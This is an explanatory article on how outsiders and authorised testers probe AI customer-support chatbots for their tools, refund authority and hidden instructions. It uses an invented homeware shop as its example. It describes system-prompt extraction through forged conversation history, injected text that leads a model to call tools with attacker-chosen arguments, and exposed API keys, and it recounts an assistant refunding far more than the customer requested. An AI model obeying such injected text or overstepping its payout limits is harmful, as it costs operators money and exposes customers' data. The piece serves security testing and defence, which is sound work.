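# Reconnaissance of AI customer-support chatbots: what an outsider can learn about tools, refund authority and restrictions

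## What a support assistant consists of and what there is to discover

A support assistant is a chatbot that uses a large language model to answer a company's customers. A visitor opens a chat window on a shop's website, describes a problem in ordinary language and gets a reply within seconds. If the shop has connected the assistant to its order system, the assistant may also act on orders, for example by issuing a refund. Such chatbots are now common on small sites as well as large ones. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, counted the websites that carried any of 17 off-the-shelf chatbot plugins and found 10,417 in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025.

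Anyone who can open the chat window can try to find out which actions the assistant can take, which documents it draws on, how much money it can pay out and what it must refuse. Reconnaissance means gathering such facts before any attempt to misuse the system. Fraudsters do it, and so do testers hired by companies to find weaknesses before fraudsters do.

### From the chat window to the refund and back

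Harrow Lane is an invented online homeware shop. Suppose a customer tells its support assistant that a $48 lamp arrived with a cracked base and asks for a refund.

The customer's browser first sends the message to a server. Kaya and colleagues found two routes among the 17 plugins they studied. With the seven WordPress plugins, the website's own server passes the message to the company that runs the model. With the other ten, which are commercial products for any kind of site, the plugin vendor's servers pass it on. Some part of this chain also has to store the conversation so far. Eight of the plugins store it in the visitor's browser, which sends all or part of the history with each new message.

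Before the model runs, software assembles the text the model will read. The system prompt comes first. It contains the operator's hidden instructions, which at Harrow Lane set the tone, list what the assistant must refuse and give two rules on refunds. The conversation so far and the customer's new message follow. Retrieval then adds passages from a document store, in this case the paragraph of the returns policy on damaged goods. Many operators also run a guardrail, a filter or classifier outside the model that blocks or flags incoming or outgoing messages.

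The model also receives a list of tools, which are functions it can call. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description and the arguments it takes. Harrow Lane's refund tool takes an order number and an amount. The model only produces text; when that text has the form of a tool call, the surrounding software runs the function and returns the result to the model. For the lamp, the model calls the order lookup, gets the price and delivery date, and then calls the refund tool with the order number and an amount of $48.

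That call goes to the back end, the company's ordinary software behind the tools, where orders and payments are stored and actions are carried out. The back end runs its own checks on whether the order exists, whether the customer paid for it and whether the amount is acceptable, then either pays or returns an error. The model reads the outcome and writes the reply.

A customer sees only the messages exchanged with the assistant, so an outside tester has to infer what happens between them. Researchers who test such agents build the same arrangement. In Yao and colleagues' *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark with a simulated retail shop, the agent has a written policy and a set of tools. It can read or change the shop's database only through those tools, and the simulated customer cannot see what passes between agent and tools. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) also describes later benchmarks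 of this family as having tools, a database and a policy.

Some of these tools are riskier to test than others. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides the tools of *τ-bench* into database queries, such as retrieving order details, and database mutations, such as processing refunds or updating an account. A tester can look up an order repeatedly without changing anything, but each successful refund moves money.

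### Where a refund limit can sit

A shop that wants to cap what its assistant pays out can write the cap in four places.

- **The published policy.** Anyone can read the returns page, but its text has no effect on the software unless retrieval feeds it to the model. Harrow Lane's page sets a 30-day window for returns and mentions no sum.
- **The system prompt.** Harrow Lane's tells the assistant to refund no more than $75 per order and $150 per customer per month.
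- **The tool's settings.** The code that runs a refund call can reject an amount above a set maximum before the call reaches the payment system. Harrow Lane has set no maximum here.
- **The back end.** Harrow Lane's payment software accepts any single refund up to $200 and rejects anything larger.

The $75 and $200 limits are of different kinds. A stated restriction is one that appears in the assistant's instructions or in what it tells a customer. An enforced restriction is one that the back end imposes regardless of what the model does. A maximum in the tool's settings is enforced if code checks it, but merely stated if it appears only in the description the model reads.

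If a customer asks for $120 back for a rug, the system prompt forbids the refund but the back end would pay it, so only the model's adherence to its instructions prevents the payment. Refund authority means the refunds that the assistant can cause to be paid without a person's approval, so at Harrow Lane it extends to $200 at a time. The monthly rule is even weaker, because the back end has no monthly limit and a model that starts each chat afresh can apply the rule only if a tool shows what the customer has already received.

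Model providers train their models to give the operator's system prompt more authority than a customer's message, a tool's output or a retrieved document. Kaya and colleagues tested how well this holds up against prompt injection, text that gets a model to follow instructions its operator did not authorise. When a plugin kept the operator's instructions properly separate from other text, injected text got chatbots to do unauthorised tasks, such as writing code, in 0 to 25% of cases; when the plugin broke that separation, the figure was 25 to 100%. Stricter wording in the system prompt could block such tasks, but it gave only limited protection when an attack tried to make the model call a tool with arguments the attacker chose. A refund amount is one such argument. The study covered plugins that mostly serve small organisations and left out enterprise platforms such as Zendesk, so the percentages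 may not apply to a large retailer. Stricter wording is probably a weak protection for tools there too, since it serves the same purpose.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, writes in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that the system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control, and that authorisation checks belong in deterministic software that an auditor can inspect. In one of its examples, a bank's chatbot has a daily transaction limit of $5,000 in its system prompt, and OWASP writes that an attacker who learns the limit can then exceed it. That is true only if no software behind the model enforces the limit. Elsewhere in the same entry, OWASP says that the main fault is leaving authorisation to the model and that disclosure matters less.

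OWASP has since revised the list. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition renames the entry "hidden context exposure" and widens it to cover any text meant only for the model that an attacker can read back. That would include tool descriptions and internal documents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that "excessive agency", the risk from giving a model too much power to act, now ranks third.

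### The answer key at Harrow Lane

A tester who reports that an assistant has six tools may be right, may have missed some, or may have included one that does not exist. Only the operator can confirm which. An answer key is the operator's list of the assistant's tools, sources and limits, used to score a tester's findings. Harrow Lane's answer key has 24 entries.

| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Tools (8) | Product search; order lookup; return label; refund; store credit; address change; transcript by email; handover to staff |
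| Knowledge sources (4) | Help articles; returns policy; product care guides; the staff handbook on complaints |
| Restrictions (9) | Discuss only the customer's own orders; ask for order number and email address before a lookup; no refund after 30 days; no refund on made-to-order goods; no address change after dispatch; send transcripts only to the address on the order; offer no discount codes; pass any report of injury to staff; do not reveal the instructions |
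| Refund limits (3) | $75 per order; $150 per customer per month; $200 per single refund |

Product search and order lookup only read data. The other six tools change a record, send something or take up an employee's time. Three of the knowledge sources hold material the shop publishes anyway, while the staff handbook was never meant for customers. The restrictions are enforced in different ways. The back end blocks address changes once a parcel has left the warehouse, regardless of the model's output. Only the system prompt keeps the assistant from promising a discount code.

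### Reconnaissance, discovery and exploitation

Security teams call this kind of fact-finding reconnaissance. It is one of the tactics in ATLAS, a catalogue of the ways people attack AI systems, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage. MITRE's *Reconnaissance* defines this tactic as gathering information about an AI system, actively or passively, to plan later operations.

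MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists the two entries that best fit a support assistant under Discovery, a separate tactic from Reconnaissance. Discovery covers what an attacker does to get oriented in a system, often after breaking in. That sequence is hard to apply to a public chat window, because a visitor can question the model without breaking into anything. For a support assistant, reconnaissance in the ordinary sense therefore includes both tactics.

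One of the two, MITRE's *Discover LLM System Information*, concerns the text that steers the model, which an attacker may find in a configuration file or draw out in conversation. It has three subdivisions:

- *System Prompt* covers the operator's instructions. Harrow Lane's would give away the $75 and $150 limits and most of the nine restrictions.
- *System Instruction Keywords* covers words with a special meaning for the model, such as the exact name of the refund function.
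- *Special Character Sets* covers the markers that separate one part of the model's input from another, for instance a retrieved passage from the customer's message.

The other, MITRE's *Discover AI Agent Configuration*, concerns what the model is connected to. An attacker may get into the operator's dashboard or files, but MITRE also lists the plainest method there is, asking the agent which tools it has. This entry has four subdivisions:

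- *Embedded Knowledge* covers the data sources an agent can reach, which may include customer data, internal policies or even credentials. At Harrow Lane the prize would be the staff handbook.
- *Tool Definitions* covers the list of tools, from which an outsider learns what actions the agent can carry out. MITRE singles out the ability to send email, since it gives an attacker a way to get data out. Harrow Lane's transcript tool has that ability.
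- *Activation Triggers* covers the events that set an agent to work, such as an incoming email or a new document.
- *Call Chains*, which MITRE added in March 2026, covers paths in the software that lead from a user's text to a point where the system runs code.

Most of what a retail tester looks for falls under the ATLAS entries *System Prompt*, *Embedded Knowledge* and *Tool Definitions*. ATLAS has no separate entry for spending limits. A tester can learn a refund limit from the system prompt if the operator wrote it there, and otherwise only by observing what the system does.

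Exploitation begins when someone uses these facts to get something they have no right to. Learning that Harrow Lane's assistant has a refund tool, or that it has instructions to stop at $75, is reconnaissance, while obtaining $120 for a rug that arrived in perfect condition is exploitation. People disagree about how to classify some acts. MITRE's *Extract LLM System Prompt* treats extracting the prompt through prompt injection as a separate technique, and ATLAS lists it under Exfiltration, its category for data theft, because the text can be valuable intellectual property. The same act can therefore count as discovery or theft, depending on whether the person wants to understand the system or have the text itself. A trial refund is just as hard to classify, because the person learns a fact about the system by receiving real money.

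### Where the facts come from, and who collects them

A black-box test uses only what an outside user can send and see, which limits it to four sources of information. The first is public pages, including help articles, the returns policy and anything the chatbot's vendor has published about its customers. The second is the page code and traffic that the browser loads and sends while the chat window is open. The third is the assistant's statements about itself, and the fourth is what it does when a customer asks for something.

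The returns page, the assistant's answers and its behaviour reveal different facts. Harrow Lane's returns page does not mention the $75 limit. If a customer asks, the assistant might give the right figure or a wrong one, since a language model can give a plausible but inaccurate account of its instructions. If the assistant agreed to refund $60 but passed a request for $90 to staff, its behaviour would indirectly show the limit. OWASP notes that people can work out many of a system's rules by using it and watching the results, without seeing the rules' wording. The $200 limit is harder to discover because the model has no information about it, and no refund will come near it as long as the assistant follows its instructions.

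The web security company Akamai uses the term "AI reconnaissance" for learning what an assistant does, what it can access, which tools it may use and what it refuses. Its testers found that public assistants were guarded when asked directly for sensitive data but shared this kind of context much more freely. Each question looks harmless, but together the answers show how the application is set up. Akamai, which sells a product that filters such questions, writes only about attackers, but other people ask these questions too.

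Customers want to know whether the chat can settle their problem or whether they should call. Testers work through the list with the owner's permission. Auditors compare the refunds the assistant will give with what the company's rules allow. A competitor may be more interested in the wording of the system prompt or the contents of the document store than in refunds. Fraudsters want to know what refunds the assistant can issue and which requests go to a person for review. A customer with a broken lamp and a fraudster pretending to have one may ask in the same words whether the assistant can issue a refund by itself, so the operator has to choose an answer that suits both.

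## Getting permission, setting limits and deciding how to score the test

Unlike a fraudster, a tester agrees with the shop before sending the first message on which systems to test and what to do if something goes wrong. The agreement should also set how the shop will score the findings, because it is easy to choose a flattering rule once the results are in.

### Who has to give permission

Harrow Lane can permit tests of its own website, order system and refund software. If it rents the chat window from a vendor, the chat servers and the model belong to other companies. The tester needs to know who owns each part and to get the vendor's written consent for anything the vendor's terms do not already allow.

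Some companies publish standing permission to test their systems. A bug-bounty programme pays outsiders who report security flaws, and many programmes include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. GitHub promises not to pursue civil or criminal action over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy, and grants a limited exemption from its other site rules. IBM's (2025) policy protects people who access a computer solely to test or investigate a security flaw, who avoid harm while doing so, and who use what they learn mainly to improve security.

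It is unclear whether wording like IBM's covers a chatbot that tells a stranger its refund limit, since nothing in the software has failed in the usual sense. HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a separate safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action, waive some of its terms of service and support a researcher whom a third party pursues. The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls, so if Harrow Lane adopted it, a tester would still not have the vendor's permission. According to HackerOne's guidance for programme owners, adopting the safe harbour also does not expand the list of systems open to testing.

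The model provider may offer less protection. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer of foundation models, the general-purpose models that such assistants run on, gave outside evaluators comprehensive protection. Policies may have changed since.

Bounty permission can cover a live support chatbot. In *From Recon to Full System Prompt Exfiltration*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, Akdag reports extracting the complete system prompt and tool descriptions from such a chatbot within an authorised scope. Harrow Lane's letter should be as specific as a good bounty scope. It should name the testers, the dates and the chat channels, state whether they may attempt prompt injection or only ask questions, and say what they may do with the system prompt if they obtain it.

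### The law where permission is missing or unclear

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US federal law against unauthorised access. In 2022, according to CyberScoop, the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges under the Act over good-faith security research. That policy applies to federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue, and one has sued three competitors over attempts to get information out of its assistant.

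OpenEvidence, which runs a medical search tool built on a language model, sued its rival Pathway Medical in February 2025. In its complaint, OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had repeatedly tried to manipulate the tool into revealing its full system prompt. It also accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to gain access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025). The claims included theft of trade secrets, computer fraud and breach of contract. In its motion to dismiss, Pathway (2025) argued that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not apply to public websites and that OpenEvidence had failed to identify a trade secret.

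No court decided who was right. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway suit in October 2025, after Doximity, another company it was suing, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence kept the right to bring the claims again. A similar suit against Veracity Health ended in a settlement, but its terms were not available when Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) appeared.

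OpenEvidence's case against Doximity has gone further. OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret claims, but a federal judge in Massachusetts allowed its claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment to proceed, Bloomberg Law reports. Doximity may also pursue its counterclaims. A tester without permission can no longer assume that a court would dismiss such a suit at the start, although the order does not establish that Doximity broke any law.

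US law has not settled whether coaxing a system prompt out of an assistant that anyone may use counts as unauthorised access, or whether the prompt can be a trade secret at all. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, a legal guide, links the second question to whether outsiders can readily ascertain the information by proper means. Harrow Lane's chat window needs no login, so the allegation about stolen credentials would not apply there, but a claim for breach of the website's terms of use still might.

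British law is stricter as written. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access an offence and gives researchers no specific defence. In February 2026 the opposition proposed a compulsory review of whether to add one (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). In May the government announced that it would reform the Act through a National Security Bill (Computer Weekly, *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*).

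The planned defence may be of little use to people who test chatbots. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* cites sources briefed on the plan, who said the defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems, and only by British nationals with an accreditation that about 300 people hold. Testers would also have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability. Questioning an assistant is probably not scanning, and having to stop at the first vulnerability would prevent the repeated sessions needed for a reliable result. The Home Office says it is still refining the proposal, and the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* describes reform as still expected. For now, a tester in Britain depends on the owner's authorisation.

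### Test orders, a staging copy and a stop rule

Harrow Lane should create at least two test customers, so that testers can check whether the assistant discusses another person's order without exposing a real customer's order. The test orders need to cover the cases that are treated differently under the rules: a lamp delivered last week, one delivered two months ago, a made-to-order table, a parcel still in the warehouse and one already on its way.

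Testers can try the two read-only tools, product search and order lookup, on the live site with these accounts. They should test the other six on a staging copy, a duplicate of the shop's software with invented orders and a payment system that moves no money. The copy should have the same model, system prompt, tool settings and $200 back-end limit as the live shop. Without that limit, a test would overstate the refunds customers can get from the chatbot. Transcripts should go only to mailboxes the testers own.

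A stop rule lists the events that require testers to stop sending messages until a named person at the shop replies. Sensible entries are a real customer's details appearing in the chat, real money moving, a tool acting on an order outside the test set, and the live site slowing down. Testers note ordinary weaknesses, such as the assistant reciting the staff handbook, and carry on.

Customer data can appear even when nobody asks for it. Kaya and colleagues came across live chatbots that leaked email addresses and past customer-service conversations. A tester who sees such data should ask no follow-up questions, keep only a redacted note and tell the shop the same day. According to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026), a 2025 Portuguese law protects good-faith research even without explicit permission, on conditions that include reporting immediately and deleting any data within 10 days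 of the problem being resolved. Harrow Lane could write the same 10-day deletion deadline into its contract, and it should ask the vendor what happens to the copies in the chat logs.

The shop also has to decide whether the exposure is a data breach it must report. HackerOne notes that some privacy laws are unclear about this for security research, and that clear authorisation in advance may help distinguish a test from a breach.

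### How the Santa Barbara team tested live websites

Kaya's team, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had no such agreement with the owners of the 300 live websites it studied, though they could opt out. The team tried to extract system prompts from the sites' chatbots. Every request included the team's contact details and came from an internet address that led to a public page explaining the study and how to opt out. The researchers kept the data within the team, worked in temporary sessions and left no lasting changes except entries in the chatbots' logs.

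The researchers were more cautious with tools. Asking a chatbot about its tools could have triggered one and changed something on the site, so they read the tool details that one plugin already sent to every visitor's browser. They tested attacks on tools only in a local simulation. They left out tools that site owners had built themselves, although they considered these likely targets, because assessing them would have required invasive probing. They also did not plant any text on live sites; to learn whether shop chatbots read customer reviews, they asked about existing reviews and sent each chatbot at most five queries.

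In October 2024 Kaya and colleagues told the developers of all eight affected plugins about a flaw that let visitors forge the conversation history. Four developers replied within three days. The team had chosen the most widely used plugin for its live tests, partly because the plugin had a bug-bounty programme. By December that plugin's developer had moved its message handling to the server.

These precautions kept the risk of damage low, but they are a weaker basis for testing than consent. An opt-out helps only owners who notice the traffic, and it isn't clear that a plugin developer can give permission for every shop that installed the plugin. Testers working for Harrow Lane should also provide contact details and disclose their findings promptly. With permission and a staging copy, they can also trigger the tools that the Santa Barbara team had to avoid.

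### Scoring claims against the answer key

Suppose a tester submits 20 claims about Harrow Lane, and 15 of them match different entries in the 24-fact answer key. Recall, the share of the key that the tester found, is 15 out of 24, or 62.5%. Precision, the share of the tester's claims that match the key, is 15 out of 20, or 75%.

Both figures depend on what counts as a match. Before it reads the claims, the shop should decide whether "The assistant has a refund limit" matches the entry for a limit of $75 per order. It should also require evidence for each claim, such as the session and message that support it. Otherwise a tester can raise recall by guessing, for example, that the assistant can look up an order, since most shop assistants can.

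The key can also be wrong, for instance because nobody remembered an old tool, so the operator should check each unsupported claim against the software. If two of the five turned out to be true, the key would grow to 26 facts and the tester would have 17 matches, raising recall to 65% and precision to 85%.

A tester with an overall score of 62.5% might have found all three refund limits or none of them. Separate scores for tools, knowledge sources, restrictions and refund limits would show which.

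### Why testers have to repeat their sessions

A language model's output is partly random, so a question that reveals a fact in one session may not in the next. If a fact surfaces with probability *p* in each session, and the sessions are independent, the chance of missing it in all *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a fact surfaces in 30% of sessions, the chance of missing it is 17% after five sessions (0.7⁵) and 3% after ten (0.7¹⁰), and it takes many more sessions to find rarer facts as reliably.

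| Fact surfaces in | Missed by 5 sessions | Missed by 10 | Missed by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of sessions | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 10% of sessions | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 5% of sessions | 77% | 60% | 36% |

Kaya and colleagues ran each setting of their simulated attacks 10 times. An attack that works one time in ten would fail in all 10 runs 35% of the time, so a score of zero is weak evidence that the attack never works.

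The formula assumes that each session starts afresh. If the assistant remembers the customer's account, or the shop edits the system prompt halfway through the test, the sessions are no longer comparable. Testers should also vary their wording, because repeating a question that could never reveal the fact doesn't help.

More sessions also give the model more chances to invent something. If it describes a particular nonexistent tool in 5% of sessions, there is a 40% chance that the tool will appear at least once in ten sessions. Reporting only what appears in two or more sessions cuts the chance of reporting the false tool to 9%, but it raises the chance of missing a real fact that surfaces in 30% of sessions from 3% to 15%. The rule also doesn't filter out mistakes that the model makes consistently.

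### Testing blind or with the answer key

Blind testers know only what any visitor knows, so their recall estimates how much a stranger could learn with the same effort. But they may spend days investigating a tool that does not exist, and they are unlikely to discover the $200 limit.

Testers who have the answer key can check directly on the staging copy whether the software enforces the refund limit. Their recall scores mean little, because they already know the answers. Their questions can also mislead them. If a tester asks whether the limit is $75, the assistant may agree only because the question suggested that figure.

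Kaya and colleagues tested both live sites and a simulation. They did not have the live sites' true system prompts to compare with, so they counted an extraction as successful if the reply had at least three sentences that read like a system prompt, with instructions addressed to the model or limits on its behaviour. A convincing made-up prompt would also have counted. In the simulation, they had written the prompts themselves and could search the output for the actual text.

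Harrow Lane can run both the blind test and the test with the key, but the blind test must come first because testers can't forget the key once they've read it. The blind testers hand in their claims, and someone who took no part in the test scores them. In a second round, testers use the key to examine the nine missed facts and the five unsupported claims. If they can confirm a missed fact only with help from the key, an outsider would probably struggle to find it. If one plain question reveals the fact, the blind round was too short or the testers asked the wrong questions.

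## What public pages, page code and network traffic show

Blind testers can learn a lot before they message the assistant. They can read what the shop and its vendor have published, then open the chat window and inspect the code and data the browser receives.

The shop's own pages are vague about the assistant. Harrow Lane's returns page gives the 30-day window, which suggests that the assistant has a rule against later refunds. But the same window applies to phone staff, and the page doesn't show whether the assistant can pay a refund at all. The vendor's documentation is usually more detailed.

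### What vendors publish about refunds

*AI Agent Actions*, a help page from the support-software company Gorgias, describes what its AI assistant can do for shops on the e-commerce platform Shopify. Three of the actions can return money to the customer. Cancelling an order refunds the full amount, removing an item refunds its price, and swapping an item for a cheaper one refunds the difference. Before cancelling an order or removing an item, the assistant checks that the shop has not yet fulfilled the order. It can also send a free replacement when a parcel is lost or arrives damaged, which costs the shop money but does not count as a refund.

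The page also describes some cases in which the assistant hands the conversation to staff, such as when a swap would make the order more expensive or when the customer wants to swap two or more items. A tester who knows that a shop uses Gorgias can therefore list its likely tools and handovers before testing.

Some vendors also publish the kinds of limit a shop can set. According to Commslayer's *New AI agent actions* (2026), shops can cap partial refunds by percentage, by amount per refund and by day, and can pay them in store credit. Each shop picks its own figures, so an outsider learns only which limits are possible. Commslayer calls these settings guardrails but does not explain whether its software enforces them or only tells the model about them.

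Vendors differ on whether a person should approve refunds. Macha, which sells a Shopify connector for AI agents, recommends letting an agent read order data freely but requiring a check before it changes anything in the store. eesel AI's *AI for refund requests in 2026* recommends human approval for the company's own refund action. It retells a developer's forum post about an assistant that refunded $708, a year's subscription, to a customer who had asked for one month's payment of $59. The story is second-hand and eesel AI has a product to sell, but it shows why a shop might want the approval step. Intercom advertises that its support assistant, Fin, can handle refunds with no human involved by checking the order, comparing the date with the returns policy, calculating a partial credit and paying it through the payment company Stripe.

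### Why a documented action may not be available

Connecting a Shopify store to Gorgias gives the assistant permission to change orders, but someone at the shop with sufficient rights must still create each action from a template and enable it. The shop can also attach conditions. For shops that soon pass their orders to an outside warehouse, Gorgias suggests allowing cancellation only if the order is less than two hours old. A tester who tried to cancel a three-hour-old order at a shop with this condition might wrongly conclude that the assistant has no cancellation tool.

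A documented refund feature may be meant for human staff. Intercom's *Handle Shopify refunds and compensation without leaving the Inbox* (2026) announces that human support workers can now refund items, issue gift cards and create replacement orders from the screen where they answer customers. Fin's *The best-performing AI Agent for ecommerce support* also says the shop's team can process refunds. A shop that uses Intercom's products might therefore leave refunds to the assistant, its staff or both, and an outsider can't tell which from the documentation.

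Many shops seem to leave such features off, at least at first, judging by the one available count. In April 2025, Kaya and colleagues found 144 chatbots with active tools among the roughly 7,600 websites that had installed the most popular plugin in their study, or about 2%. The plugin had offered tools only since February, so the share has probably grown.

A customer story or press release that names the shop is better evidence, because it ties a product to a particular customer. Security vendors publish these too. Rein Security's *Rein Enables The Next Wave of Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) names two companies that have adopted its protection for AI agents, so an outsider can learn something about their defences. Such announcements go out of date, and they seldom mention what the customer left out.

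Testers should treat an action that appears only in vendor documentation as a lead to follow up rather than a finding.

### Recognising a chatbot from the page code

Each plugin in the Santa Barbara study leaves a recognisable marker, such as a file path containing the plugin's name, in a page's HTML, the code from which the browser builds the page. Kaya and colleagues searched for the markers of their 17 plugins in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The August 2024 edition covered 38.3 million registered domains, and 10,417 of them (about 0.027%) had a marker. The researchers could compile this list without visiting any of the sites.

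A marker shows that someone installed a plugin, but the chatbot may no longer work. In September 2024 the team visited 200 of the sites, chosen at random. Of these, 195 were still online, 180 still had the marker, 162 displayed a chat window and 125 had a chatbot that answered. Thirteen of the chatbots that didn't answer had used up their OpenAI quota, so even a broken chatbot can reveal which company provides its model. In automated checks of three popular plugins, between 53% and 96% of installations worked.

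The method also misses many assistants. Besides enterprise products, the team left out website builders such as Wix, which often run the AI part of a general chat feature on their own servers. A tester who finds a known marker on Harrow Lane's page knows which vendor's documentation to read, but has learned very little if there is none.

### Tools listed in the page

The researchers could count the 144 chatbots with tools without asking any of them a question, because the most popular plugin listed each chatbot's active tools in the code of the chat window. The commonest were:

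| Tool | Chatbots |
|---|---|
| Web search through Tavily | 43 |
| Tools the site had built itself | 42 |
| Appointment links through Calendly | 40 |
| Notifications to staff through Slack | 10 |

The custom tools, which matter most to a retailer, included order tracking, handover to staff and connections to a company's own systems. Kaya and colleagues inferred from details in the page that some could query databases, help recover passwords or generate emails. Those details did not show how each tool worked, and the researchers do not mention a refund tool.

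During a conversation, the plugin also sent the visitor's browser each tool call, its arguments and its raw result. If Harrow Lane's chat window did the same, a customer who asked about a lamp would read that it arrived on Tuesday, but the order record in the traffic might contain a fraud score or a staff note. The traffic would also expose the $200 refund limit if the back end included it in the error for a rejected refund, even when the assistant's reply left it out.

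Knowing a tool's name and arguments can help an attacker misuse it. In the team's simulation, the attacker injected text that named a Slack notification tool, aiming to make the model send a link the attacker chose to a channel the operator had not approved. When the attacker could write only as an ordinary visitor, this worked in an average of 37 to 38% of runs across 11 models, regardless of how strict the system prompt was. Nearly all the successes were against Anthropic and Google models, and every model tested is now at least a year old. When the researchers added explicit rules against misuse to the tool descriptions, success rates fell by 40 to 75%.

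### What the recovered system prompts contained

The researchers also wanted to know how operators instruct their chatbots, but they could not find this in the page code of sites using the most popular plugin. They directly asked the chatbot on each of the 300 live websites, all of which used that plugin, for its system prompt. This worked in 1% of cases.

They also used the flaw that let visitors forge the conversation history, adding messages that the model would treat as the operator's or its own. Messages attributed to the operator revealed the prompt in 56% of cases, and messages attributed to the assistant did so in 55%. In all, they recovered prompts from 219 of the 300 chatbots, or 73%. The developer of this plugin has since patched the flaw. A second widely used plugin began to log a warning about forged messages but was still vulnerable when the study appeared. Akamai also describes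 attackers inserting fake messages into conversation histories.

The 73% figure is therefore of little use for judging a chatbot without the flaw, and the simulation is a better guide. In the simulation, a more persuasive request, written as an ordinary visitor's message, extracted the prompt in 28% of runs when the operator's instructions were loose and in 0 to 1% when they were stricter.

Most of the recovered prompts (76%) closely followed a template that the plugin's developer or another source had published, and 31% were exact copies. The exact copies are almost certainly genuine, since a model is very unlikely to invent a published template word for word, but the evidence that the other prompts are genuine is weaker.

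Site owners typically changed a template by naming the chatbot, adding the company's address or description, having the chatbot ask for the visitor's contact details, or adjusting the tone. Kaya and colleagues found nothing sensitive in these common changes. About 5% of the prompts included instructions to collect personal details such as names, which then also reached the plugin vendor and the model provider.

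The team reports that 97% of the prompts told the chatbot to decline questions outside its scope, though an appendix gives the figure as roughly 96%. A tester who guessed that the chatbot on one of these sites had this rule would almost always be right, even without testing it.

If a small shop uses a plugin's default settings, anyone who recognises the plugin and finds its template can guess most of the system prompt. The template doesn't include anything the shop added itself, such as Harrow Lane's $75 and $150 refund limits. Templates also change. After the team reported the flaw, the plugin's developer replaced its templates with stricter ones that expressly forbid writing code.

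Four of the 17 plugins exposed the operator's system prompt in plain text, so an outsider could read it without having to persuade the chatbot to reveal it. About 1,200 websites used these four plugins, by the study's April 2025 counts. One of the four developers fixed the problem promptly after the team reported it. A fifth plugin contacted OpenAI directly from the visitor's browser, which exposed the site owner's API key, the secret code that lets software use the model. Anyone who copied the key could run up charges on the owner's account or exhaust the owner's credit. More than 130 sites used this plugin in August 2024, and its developer had only partly fixed the problem when the study appeared.

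### Documents and models are harder to identify

Public pages show the text an assistant could have read, but an outsider can seldom tell from them whether it did. This matters for text that third parties write, such as product reviews, because someone could hide instructions for the model in it. In local tests, 15 of the 17 plugins collected third-party text along with the site's own.

To see how common this was, Kaya and colleagues picked 100 online shops with working chatbots. Customers could post reviews or comments on 41 of the sites, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The team needed only a browser to find this out, but then had to question the 36 chatbots, 13 of which gave specific details from reviews. The true number is probably higher, since the team sent few questions and several chatbots refused to discuss individual customers.

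The team had less success identifying the model behind each chatbot. It asked each one when its training data ended, since that date differs between models. Many chatbots instead gave dates from the shop's documents or the operator's instructions, so the team abandoned the method.

### Two accounts of single assistants

The newest measurements in the Santa Barbara study date from 2025. Two reports from 2026 concern individual assistants, and the only account of each case comes from the people who found the weaknesses.

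Akdag began his authorised test of a support chatbot with only a browser and no login. He reports obtaining the system prompt, the tool descriptions and a full picture of the infrastructure behind the chatbot, without special tools or a previously catalogued software vulnerability. He attributes the result to five stages, each exploiting a different design fault. The abstract does not name the chatbot or give the number of attempts, so the case shows that a support assistant can disclose this information, but not how often others would.

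According to the other report, SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026), researchers at Rein Security found a series of weaknesses in a major retailer's shopping assistant that could let attackers get past its security controls. Rein Security sells a competing approach to protecting such assistants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that existing controls fail. The report gives other retailers a reason to inspect their own assistants, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many have the same faults.

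### What an operator can check

An operator has an advantage over outsiders here because it knows what to search for. Harrow Lane should start with its vendor's documentation and note, for each action listed, whether the shop has enabled it, under what conditions, and whether a person approves it. It should add any enabled action missing from the answer key before anyone uses the key to score a test.

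Next, a staff member can open the chat window on the staging copy with the browser's developer tools running, use each of the eight tools once, and save the page code and all the traffic. The recording should include WebSocket connections, which stay open so replies can arrive piece by piece. Three of the 17 plugins used them, and a search of ordinary web requests would miss their messages. If the shop has a phone app with the same assistant, its traffic needs a separate check.

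Staff can then search the saved material for:

- a distinctive sentence from the system prompt;
- the internal names and descriptions of the eight tools;
- the refund limits of $75, $150 and $200;
- the title of the staff handbook, which may also appear if the assistant displays the sources for its answers;
- keys or passwords for the model provider and other services;
- fields in an order record that the assistant's reply did not mention.

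An exposed key is usually more urgent for the shop to deal with than an exposed tool name. The shop must cancel and replace any key that has reached a visitor's browser, because removing it from the page doesn't disable copies people have already made. The shop can decide separately how much harmless-looking tool detail to disclose.

The traffic also shows whether the browser sends earlier messages back with each new one. If it does, Harrow Lane should ask the vendor how the server detects changes to them. The shop can't rely on its chat logs to check this, because when Kaya and colleagues first examined the eight affected plugins, none displayed forged messages in the owner's dashboard.

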